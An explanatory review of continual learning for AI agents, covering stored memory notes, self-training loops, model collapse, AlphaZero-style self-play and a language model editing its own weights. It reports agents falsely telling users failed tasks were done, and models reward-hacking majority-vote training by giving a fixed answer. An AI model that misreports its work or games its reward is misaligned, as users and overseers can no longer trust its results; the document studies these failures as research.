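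A robot that must adjust its walk as soon as the floor becomes slippery cannot wait to be retrained from scratch. Someone who downloads an open model usually cannot retrain it from scratch either, because they rarely have the original data or enough computing power. These systems have to continue from their existing weights or store what they learn outside them, as agents do when they keep notes.

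## Deployed agents that keep notes on their experience

Companies usually keep a deployed agent's model weights fixed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains that updating the weights requires training equipment and a new round of safety tests, and risks catastrophic forgetting. The agent can still learn if its software saves notes on past tasks and puts them back into the model's context later. These notes can help a lot when the same task comes up again, but they often help less with new tasks and can make the agent worse when its tools change.

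### How notes change what a fixed model does

Notes work through in-context learning. For example, if an expense system rejects a certain kind of image file, a one-sentence warning in context can be enough for the model to convert the file first. A saved note can put that warning back in context the next day.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, writes one step of learning as

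(wₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(wₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here w stands for the weights, s for everything the agent's software stores outside them, e for the new experience, and U for the procedure that updates w and s. With fixed weights, wₙ₊₁ = wₙ and all learning happens in s. U usually has a language model read the record of a task and write down a lesson, so what the agent learns depends on how well that model can explain what happened.

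*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that notes are easier to revise than weights, because developers can edit a single note, while one piece of knowledge in the weights is hard to find and remove. But an agent has to search for its notes, which it doesn't have to do for knowledge in its weights. A new note can push older ones so far down the search results that the agent no longer finds them, even though every older note is still intact. The paper calls this functional forgetting.

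### One lesson from start to finish

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its business agents. In one example, an agent had to file an expense claim for a $42.75 meal. The receipt was an HEIC image that needed to be converted first. The agent tried to submit the claim without converting it, and ended up calling the submission tool twice and taking 13 steps.

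The software saved a record of these steps, and a language model turned it into a lesson: convert unsupported receipts before submitting. Later, another employee's claim came with a TIFF receipt. The software retrieved the lesson and added it to the agent's context. This time the agent converted the receipt to a PDF and submitted the claim once, in 10 steps.

The lesson carried over to a different file format, so the agent had done more than store one answer. But this is a single example, and the agent might have converted the TIFF file without the lesson. Jayaram and colleagues do not report running the second task without it.

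Each step can also fail. In CUGA, another IBM agent, part of the software never called the function that saves memories, so the memory never grew. No error appeared, and a test on 50 tasks showed no significant benefit from the memory.

If the software does save the record, the model may draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, it could have concluded from the expense claim that claims need to be submitted twice.

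The IBM system then merges similar lessons into guidelines and counts how many lessons support each one. A high count shows that a lesson came up often, but the lesson may still be wrong. One guideline with a high count was to keep loading the pages of a list until one held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had passed without memory. The developers fixed the guideline by hand so that the agent would set the limit itself and continue until it reached an empty page.

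Finally, the software must retrieve the right guideline and the agent must apply it correctly. Every step must succeed for a lesson to help, so if recording, writing, retrieving and applying it each worked 80% of the time, independently, the lesson would help only about 41% of the time.

### Learning from repeated tasks

Tablan and colleagues found clear gains when agents repeated the same tasks. They used 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent could always search about 700 policy documents. It attempted each task four times, and after every attempt it could write a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

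The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| Model | No memory | Success or failure only | Correct actions after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

These are averages over all four attempts, so they understate how much the agents had improved by the end. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48.

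The rules also helped a model that had not written them. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, well above its rate with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved with Mistral Large's rules, from 24.8% to 31.4%. Tablan and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory holds more than cached answers, and add that the simulated customer's words vary between attempts.

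But the transfer was between models, on the same 97 tasks. The first round of attempts gives some evidence about transfer between tasks, because the agent tried every task once before repeating any. By the end of that round, its memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet both models did about as well as they had without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule, so a lesson from one is little help with the next.

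The agents also lost some of what they had gained. With corrections, Mistral Large repeated a success on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The researchers ran each condition once and work for the company that makes the memory system, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Repairing a failure without learning from it

An agent that has never succeeded at a kind of task may have only its failures to learn from. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, using ten language models and three ways of storing experience. The tasks covered simulated household chores, customer service, online shopping and web navigation. For each model, they chose tasks that it had failed three times in a row.

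The agents updated their stored experience only after failures, and they received no scores, correct answers or other feedback from the evaluator. After an update, they sometimes succeeded when they retried a failed task. But they improved little on new tasks and sometimes got worse. Extending the household experiment to 800 tasks did not change this.

Some of the successful retries may have been luck. A model that solves a task 20% of the time still has about a 51% chance of failing three times in a row. The evidence that agents repaired their failures is therefore weaker than the evidence that they did not improve on new tasks.

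Many of the lessons were wrong. The researchers read the updates that the model Qwen3.5-27B made to its memory after household tasks. About 47% gave the wrong cause for the failure, and 41% treated something that had contributed to the failure as good practice. Others turned a limited observation into a general rule, in one case changing "go back before a new search" to "always go back from a results page".

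When Zhao and colleagues removed the bad lessons and kept only those they had checked by hand, retries of the original tasks went slightly better in all five combinations of model, memory system and benchmark that they tested. But in four of the five, the final score on new tasks was still no higher than with no lessons. The correct lessons were too closely tied to the details of the tasks they came from.

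Telling the agents their scores, or letting them investigate a failed attempt by continuing it, helped only a little. Learning from successful attempts helped much more. This resembles the problem in reinforcement learning, where a model needs some successes before it can learn from rewards. But the successful attempts came from tasks that the model had solved three times out of three, so some of the benefit may have come from the choice of tasks rather than from the attempts being successful.

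The IBM results show that notes can also help with new tasks. Jayaram and colleagues collected 290 lessons from training tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications such as email and shopping, and turned them into 191 guidelines. They then tested agents on 168 other tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of these with all 191 guidelines, compared with 79.8% without memory. Of the 290 lessons, 228 came from successes, and the system identified successful attempts from the benchmark's results. The new tasks used the same applications as the training tasks, so a lesson about how one application worked could be useful many times.

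### Which notes to show, and when

An agent can have good notes and still do badly if too many of them are in its context. The best number depends on the model. Jayaram and colleagues had a language model compress DeepSeek-V3.2's lessons into 12 general rules. These raised its completion rate by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the full set of guidelines. Most of those guidelines came from a single lesson each, and the short list left out their specific details.

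A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with a selection of its guidelines than with the full set. It completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 guidelines, and 55.4% with about 29 chosen for each task.

Lessons about failures are especially likely to distract an agent when nothing has gone wrong. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent with several rules for recovering from failed searches. After finding a suitable product, it kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. The rules came from ACE, a system that builds a list of advice from past tasks. Removing the failure lessons from ACE's list raised the average score on new shopping tasks from 0.335 to 0.391.

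Ji and colleagues built a separate monitor, also called Sentry, that keeps such lessons out of the agent's context until it detects a matching failure, then shows the agent at most five of them. If the agent seems to have recovered within the next ten steps, Sentry saves a new lesson. A model with 9 billion weights scored 0.495 on the same shopping tasks with the monitor and 0.186 without it.

To test the monitor more directly, the researchers copied an agent's situation at 200 points where Sentry would step in. One copy continued with help and the other without. The agents recovered in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without. It is less clear how much the stored lessons contributed. In another test on shopping tasks, Sentry started with no lessons and still scored 0.468, so much of the gain may come from noticing failures as they happen.

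### Experience that goes out of date

A correct lesson can become wrong when a tool changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simple calendar, task list and mail program. Agents first had to list a calendar event's participants in a field called "attendees". The researchers then renamed the field "guests", and the tool description in the agent's context gave the new name. Agents that had used the old version often wrote "attendees" anyway. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field, and stored an event with no participants.

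Other changes were harder to see. For example, a priority of 1 might be the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. Six models attempted the same tasks with no experience, with experience of the current version, or with experience of the other version.

| Documentation | No experience | Current experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
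| Leaves out what a number means | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The ranges in the first row cover different kinds of change. With complete documentation, the agents without experience nearly always succeeded, so the models could use the new version. The experienced agents failed because they copied their earlier action without checking it. At most 6% of them searched the documentation first, whereas the agents without experience searched it in 70% to 100% of runs when the tool description alone was not enough. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the experienced agents told the user that the task was done.

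Success fell as agents accumulated more out-of-date experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Compared with current experience, out-of-date experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the full record of the earlier task was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent relied on notes or saved scripts.

Telling the agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to check the documentation raised success to 99% if it came with the user's request. The same instruction lowered success to 29% when it was placed among the agent's standing instructions at the start of the context. If the documentation left out the answer, the instruction did not help even when it came with the request.

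The most reliable remedy was to have the agent check what the service had stored. This raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, made this check without being told to and nearly always recovered.

These were small artificial services, each with one silent change. A real service might reject the old request with an error message, which would give the agent a reason to look again. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

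### Telling learning from luck

An agent's results can change even when it has learned nothing. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure, although the overall score barely changed. If half of those switched from failure to success, the agent would appear to have learned to solve about 16 tasks.

If each of the 32 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the total would typically shift by about √32, or nearly six tasks. The researchers treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise. The gain from DeepSeek-V3.2's full set of guidelines was 16 tasks, so it is probably real. After the researchers repaired CUGA's memory, its score with GPT-4.1 rose from 71.0% to 72.4%, or about two tasks, too few to distinguish from chance.

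With DeepSeek-V3.2, IBM's memory system and ACE were about equally useful. IBM's system raised its agent's score from 79.8% to 89.3%, a gain of 9.5 points, and ACE raised its agent's score from 72.0% to 80.4%, a gain of 8.4 points. The gains are a better comparison than the final scores because the two agents used different prompts and had different scores without memory.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents over a much longer sequence. It has 120 series of five professional assignments, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its stored notes from one series to the next. The best of the 17 tested combinations of model and agent software was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It passed 42.2% of all assignments with one submission each, and 47.7% when it could revise a failed submission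 after feedback. With revisions allowed, it completed 28 of the 120 series.

| Assignment | Series that reached it | Series that passed it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The number of surviving series falls at every step, but this would happen even if the agent were learning, because one failure ends a series. The pass rates in the last column do not fall steadily, but they are hard to interpret because the series that reach the fifth assignment may be easier, while later assignments have more requirements.

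To find out how much the agent learned, researchers would need to run it again with its memory reset before each series. *Continual Learning Exam* recommends this comparison but does not report one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also proposes measuring the benefit as

ΔP = performance with accumulated memory − performance with memory reset

with everything else the same. Until someone does this, the benchmark shows that agents struggle with long series of connected work, but not how much of the difficulty comes from poor learning.

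The software around the model matters. With revision allowed, the same six models averaged 28.2% in the agent program Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in another, OpenClaw. These programs differ in more than their memory, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of learning either.

### The dispute over continual learning

Researchers and commentators disagree about how much AI is held back by its inability to learn on the job as people do. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, called continual learning a huge bottleneck in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over 100 hours trying to build useful language-model tools for producing the podcast. His editors improved with practice, but the models did not. He compares the use of notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, where each leaves after one mistake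 and the next has only written instructions to learn from. He put even odds on AI learning white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now leads Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic. Transformer quotes him as saying in August 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

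Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to Patel's essay on Dwarkesh Podcast that AI and human learning differ in degree, not in kind. In his view, current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience. The results from 2026 fit both points. Experienced agents in Xu and colleagues' tests nearly always reported their failures as successes, and the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied learned little that applied to new tasks.

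Others doubt that the problem is so important. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that language models could transform the world without continual learning. Claude Opus 5's results in *Continual Learning Exam* give this some support. It passed 79% of the first assignments with a single submission, before it had any experience of the series. But it completed only 20% of the series under the same conditions, so work that builds up over time remains much harder.

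By late 2026, companies including IBM had released products that update an agent's memory. Anthropic offers a preview of a feature called dreaming, which reorganizes an agent's stored memories, removes outdated entries and resolves contradictions in favor of the newest entry. This could help when the memory contains evidence of a change, but it would probably not have helped the agents in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which had usually recorded nothing that contradicted their old habits.

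Updating weights after release is less advanced than keeping notes. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that changes its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that keeping updates in a separate part of the network reduces forgetting but causes other problems, such as gradual drift. All 17 systems in *Continual Learning Exam* ran with fixed weights.

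On this evidence, Douglas's prediction has not come true, although people may disagree about what counts as satisfying. Amodei was partly right, since plain text notes substantially improved IBM's agent on new tasks without training. The same result suggests that Patel's saxophone comparison was too pessimistic about written instructions. Patel's later forecast, published on Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, has held up best so far. He expected AI companies to release early forms of continual learning in 2026 that would count as progress, and he expected human-level learning to take another five to ten years.

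## Models trained on their own outputs

A language model can also train on its own answers. In the usual loop, the model writes several answers to each question, something selects the better ones, the model trains on the selection, and the new version writes the next batch. If a proof checker or a test suite selects the answers, every round adds information from outside the model. A model that selects its own answers trains without that information, so it can improve only as far as it can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

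### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap: Examining the Self-Improvement Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measure this ability with the generation–verification gap:

gap = average quality of the selected answers − average quality of all the answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 20 are right. A verifier that accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones keeps 16 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The selection is 40% correct, compared with 20% of the original answers, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A verifier that picks 40 answers at random keeps, on average, 8 right answers and 32 wrong ones, which is 20% correct. The gap is then zero, and training on the selected answers would not improve the model.

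The first verifier is useful even though most of the answers it accepts are wrong, because it only has to accept right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If its acceptance rates stayed the same and each round of training made the model reproduce the mix of accepted answers exactly, the share of correct answers would rise from 20% to 40% after one round, 64% after two and 83% after three.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. On mathematics problems, the smallest models got some answers right but had no positive gap under nearly every judging method. Among larger models, the gap grew with pretraining compute if the model reasoned before scoring an answer and the gap was measured relative to the room left for improvement.

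The gap also depended on the task. The table gives results for Qwen2 models on trivia questions and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

| Model size (weights) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that doesn't know the answer can't recognize it either. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, because checking only requires confirming that each row, column and block contains every number once. But only the largest models benefited from this, since a model can fail to carry out even an easy check.

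### Why the gap closes

Song and colleagues tested how long self-training keeps working by repeating the loop on school mathematics problems with four Qwen1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the large models as in the small ones. Some of the first-round improvement in the two smaller models came from learning to write answers in the required format.

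The models' answers also became less varied. Their accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the share of problems they solved at least once in many attempts fell, as often happens in reinforcement learning with an outside verifier. Song and colleagues suggest that the models settled on wrong answers to some questions.

This can happen even if the verifier is good on average. Suppose that on one question the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time, and that its verifier accepts the right answer half the time and the wrong one 90% of the time. After one round, the right answer's share falls to 19%, and after two it falls to 12%. Repeated selection pushes the model toward whichever answer to each question the verifier accepts most often, and once the model always gives that answer, further selection has no effect.

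Judging a model's answers better helps up to a point. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed three different kinds of check, the gap for the largest Qwen2 model was 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for each check alone. Stronger models were better verifiers, but their errors were harder to detect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes theoretical work that treats self-training as sharpening, which makes a model more likely to give the good answers it could already give. According to the overview, the verifier's accuracy limits how much sharpening can achieve.

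### Model collapse

Some training loops don't select which outputs the model learns from. As AI-generated text spreads on the web, developers may unintentionally train new models on the output of old ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can lead to model collapse. The models first lose the rare cases in the original data, and later versions produce a narrow range of outputs that barely resembles that data.

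A bell curve is the simplest example. Suppose the original data have a variance of 1. A learner fits a bell curve to 100 samples, draws 100 new samples from that curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average this estimate is only 99/100 of the variance of the curve they came from. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is

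(99/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37% of its original value.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. In a typical run, the variance falls to a little over a third of its original value after 100 rounds, while a minority of runs with much larger variances keep the average at 1.

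The same paper shows that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round, so collapse could be very slow with the huge datasets that language models use. Rare items disappear much sooner. If each round makes a new text of the same length by copying words at random from the previous one, a word that appears once in the original has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, compared with about 82% for a word that appears ten times.

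Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later version on text written by the version before. Performance on real text got worse. The later versions wrote more text that the first model would have been likely to write, but also some that it would never have written. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

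### Keeping the original data

The bell-curve learner throws away its old data after every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that developers usually add new data to what they already have. They compared the two practices in a simple linear model. If E is the error after the first round, which uses only real data, then after n rounds

error with old data replaced = E × n

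error with all data kept = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

| Rounds | Old data replaced | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × E | 1 × E |
| 10 | 10 × E | 1.55 × E |
| 100 | 100 × E | 1.63 × E |

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When the learner keeps everything, the data from round n make up only 1/n of the collection, so their random error shifts the fit by 1/n as much and adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error.

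Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million weights trained on short children's stories. Errors rose over the rounds when synthetic stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the data. The larger dataset was not the only reason keeping the data helped, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when they replaced the old data with an equally large set of synthetic stories. In a model that generated faces, keeping the data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses gradually disappeared.

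Keeping the old data prevents collapse, but it doesn't make the synthetic data useful. In the linear model, the learner would have done better to stop after the first round.

Generating more samples each round can also limit the damage. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calculates that if the number of samples doubles each round, the squared error in estimating a bell curve's mean never exceeds twice its value with real data alone, even if the learner discards all the real data after the first round. However, the work of generating and processing the samples also doubles each round.

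*Context Collapse* (2026) describes work on "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. But *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that keeping as little as 1% real data changes the outcome of its own collapse theorem. The findings are compatible because they concern different problems. If 0.1% of a dataset has a systematic error, adding more data with the same proportion of errors won't remove the bias, but the bias won't necessarily grow from one round of training to the next.

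In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some definitions count any rise in a model's error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. They conclude that developers can readily avoid the most widely publicized forms of collapse, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Schaeffer also worked on the experiments with Gerstgrasser, so the two papers are not independent.

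### Self-play in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known case of a system that improved greatly by training on its own output. It started with random moves in chess, shogi and Go, learned only from games against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs.

Its neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search procedure then used the network to examine many continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network's first suggestion. After each game, the network trained to suggest the moves the search had selected and to predict the game's result, which made the next search stronger.

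Several conditions made this possible. The rules were exact, so the search could work out the consequences of any move. Every game ended in a definite result, so AlphaZero did not have to rely on its own estimate of how well it had played. It could also play as many games as its computers allowed. Because it played against itself, its opponent was always about equally strong, so it won some games and lost others instead of facing a long run of defeats with nothing to learn from.

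Many tasks lack these conditions. A medical researcher can't simulate a new drug exactly, may wait years to learn whether it works, and can run only a few trials.

### Models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite AlphaZero in *Absolute Zero* as a precedent for training language models without human-written problems. They had one model both invent programming problems and solve them. For a program that doubles a number and adds 3, the model might have to predict the output for 5, find an input that gives 13, or work out the program from examples. Python ran the programs to check that the problems were valid and the answers were right.

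The model also earns a reward for each problem it invents:

reward = 1 − share of attempts that solve the problem

except that the reward is 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one that it solves seven times earns 0.125. This steers the model toward problems that are hard but still produce some successes to learn from.

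Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. The training also carried over to mathematics, where two 7-billion-weight models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points. Specialist coding models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gained an average of only 0.65 points there. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from huge amounts of human writing and code. The gains compare models before and after training, so they do not show how long the loop could keep improving them.

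R-Zero, another system from 2025, has one copy of a model write questions and another copy, the solver, answer them. It has no Python to check the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the most common answer will usually be right and provide a useful training signal. But if the solver gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, training will usually reward that mistake. This becomes more likely as the questions get harder.

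Research suggests that the gains from this kind of voting do not last. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes experiments from 2025 in which majority-vote rewards at first improved both the model's answers and the quality of the votes. With prolonged training, the model learned to exploit the reward and its performance suddenly collapsed. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a similar case in which models learned to ignore the question and give a fixed answer.

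A model that answers "0" to everything gets a perfect score from the vote, because all 16 answers in a group agree and each earns a reward of 1. In the group-based method described earlier, equal rewards produce no update, so the vote does not correct the model.

A stronger model may learn better than a weaker one when neither is given outside answers. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), models with at least 12 billion weights came closer to the results of training with correct answers, whereas a model with 1 billion often changed right answers to wrong ones. On logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, a model with 4 billion weights taught itself to do better when the puzzles had two or three people, but struggled to progress to puzzles with six to eight unless it received the correct answers. The paper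 notes that other studies have improved models with as few as 1.5 billion weights, so size is not the only factor.

Connecting the loop to an outside source also helps. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model writes questions for a second copy that learns to answer them with a search tool. As the solver improves, the question writer gets less reward for easy questions and has to make them harder. Running Python code can show what a program does, but a search tool can also supply facts missing from the model's training data.

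Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and consistently found that self-training works when answers can be checked reliably, as in programming and mathematics, and degrades when they can't. Proof checkers give the strongest signal, and a model's unaided judgment of itself gives the weakest. Most of these papers appeared in 2026, so few have had time to be independently replicated. The survey also leaves out any unpublished work at the leading AI companies.

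### Must self-training degrade?

Some researchers make a more general argument, that a closed loop cannot keep improving a model whatever its design. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that a loop in which the model writes both the questions and the answers cannot add information on its own. This fits a standard result called the data processing inequality. If a model's outputs Y depend on the world W only through the model M, then

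I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The model's outputs therefore can't reveal more about the world than the model already contains.

A model cannot learn who won last night's football match by training on its own outputs. But it can become more capable without gaining information in this sense. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaZero still had much to learn. Similarly, the rules of arithmetic determine every product, but a model that learns to multiply quickly has gained a useful ability. The inequality also does not limit a training loop that uses a search tool or an outside test, because the training data then depend on more than the model.

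The theorem of Shumailov and colleagues covers only a learner that fits a bell curve, draws the same number of samples every round, trains on just the newest ones, and does not select among them. Changing these assumptions can change the result, as the experiments with accumulated data show.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) says that models trained on their own outputs inevitably degrade, but its definition of forgetting includes any change in a model's predictions caused by that training. The paper calls this explanation tautological. The paper doesn't prove that the model must get worse at any particular task.

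*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* adds a theoretical counterexample. In it, each generation of a simple network learns from data that the previous one produced, and the data settle into a stable, structured form instead of decaying. According to the paper, the theory still has to be extended to nonlinear networks, which include all current language models.

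The mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) hypothesize, by analogy, that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system can cross only if it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. They find no evidence that current language models can do this. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether it would be an improvement, although a system can still try a particular change and measure the result.

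## Systems that edit their own weights or code

A system can also change its own weights or code directly and keep the changes that test well. To improve this way, it has to find a useful change and recognize it as useful. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 27 billion weights that did both. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but its gains did not build on one another, and three smaller versions of the model failed.

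The preprint appeared on 16 November 2026. By 26 November, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) had found no independent replication.

### Editing weights without training

The model belongs to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. In each session, it received its graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace where it could read its weights and write new values. The software blocked gradient descent and every other kind of training. The model could run itself up to 20 times to inspect its activations or to answer practice problems with and without an edit. It then submitted the edit or withdrew it.

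At the start of its first session, the model got 61.7% of 256 practice problems right and ran out of tokens on 35.2%, so it was right on about 95% of the problems it finished. In some of the unfinished ones, it had already found the result but kept repeating that it was about to write it down. Most of the room for improvement was in getting the model to finish its answers before it ran out of tokens.

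In its second session, the model compared its activations on 20 answers that it had finished with those on 20 that had run out of tokens. The difference between the two averages in layer 8 gave it a direction u, which it scaled to length 1. It then edited the two weight matrices that produce the layer's output:

new W = W − 0.05 · uuᵀW

This shrinks each matrix's output along u by 5%. For example, if u points along the first of two coordinates, an output of (10, 4) becomes (9.5, 4).

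The researchers tested this edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The edited model alone was right in 289 cases and the original alone in 247, so the gain was statistically significant but small.

The model needed quick tests to find this edit. In the first session, each answer could use up to 16,384 tokens, and the model had time for only five comparisons. That session's edit helped on ten problems the model had picked because it got stuck on them, but not on a broader set of 30, so the model withdrew it. In the second session, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model ran 15 comparisons and rejected several edits to later layers before settling on layer 8.

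### Eight sessions from the same starting point

The larger gains came from eight further sessions with an extra check. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested the edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model withdrew in five sessions. In sessions 1, 2 and 8, it submitted edits that raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the 0.5-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. According to The Rio Times, the model submitted nothing in two earlier sessions.

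The best edit added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in every layer of a particular type. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens.

Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last one, so the total gain was 6.6 points, not the 11.1 that the three edits add up to. Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy never fell over the eight sessions, but this depended on the order of the sessions. If session 8 had come before session 2, replacing session 8's edit with session 2's would have lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers suggest that an edited model could edit itself again. Until someone tries this, there is no evidence that the improved model would make better edits than the original.

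The edits probably let the model use an ability it already had. Earlier in November, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, edit a small model that often got stuck repeating itself. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The Rio Times reports that Astra could not improve another small model, which rarely repeated itself. Neither project shows a model writing new knowledge into its weights.

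### Why the smaller models failed

The smaller Qwen models, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, had the same tools and the same problem as the largest one. They often ran out of tokens but were usually right when they finished.

About 90% of the code that the 2-billion-weight model wrote failed, and the model never ran itself. It once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model ran 17 comparisons, in which the original solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. It kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

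To rule out the possibility that the smaller models had no useful edit available, the researchers damaged a copy of each model by overwriting eight rows of one weight matrix with random noise. This guaranteed that a repair existed, since restoring the old values would undo the damage. The undamaged model did the reasoning, and all the tests ran on the damaged copy. None of the four damaged copies solved any of 200 new problems.

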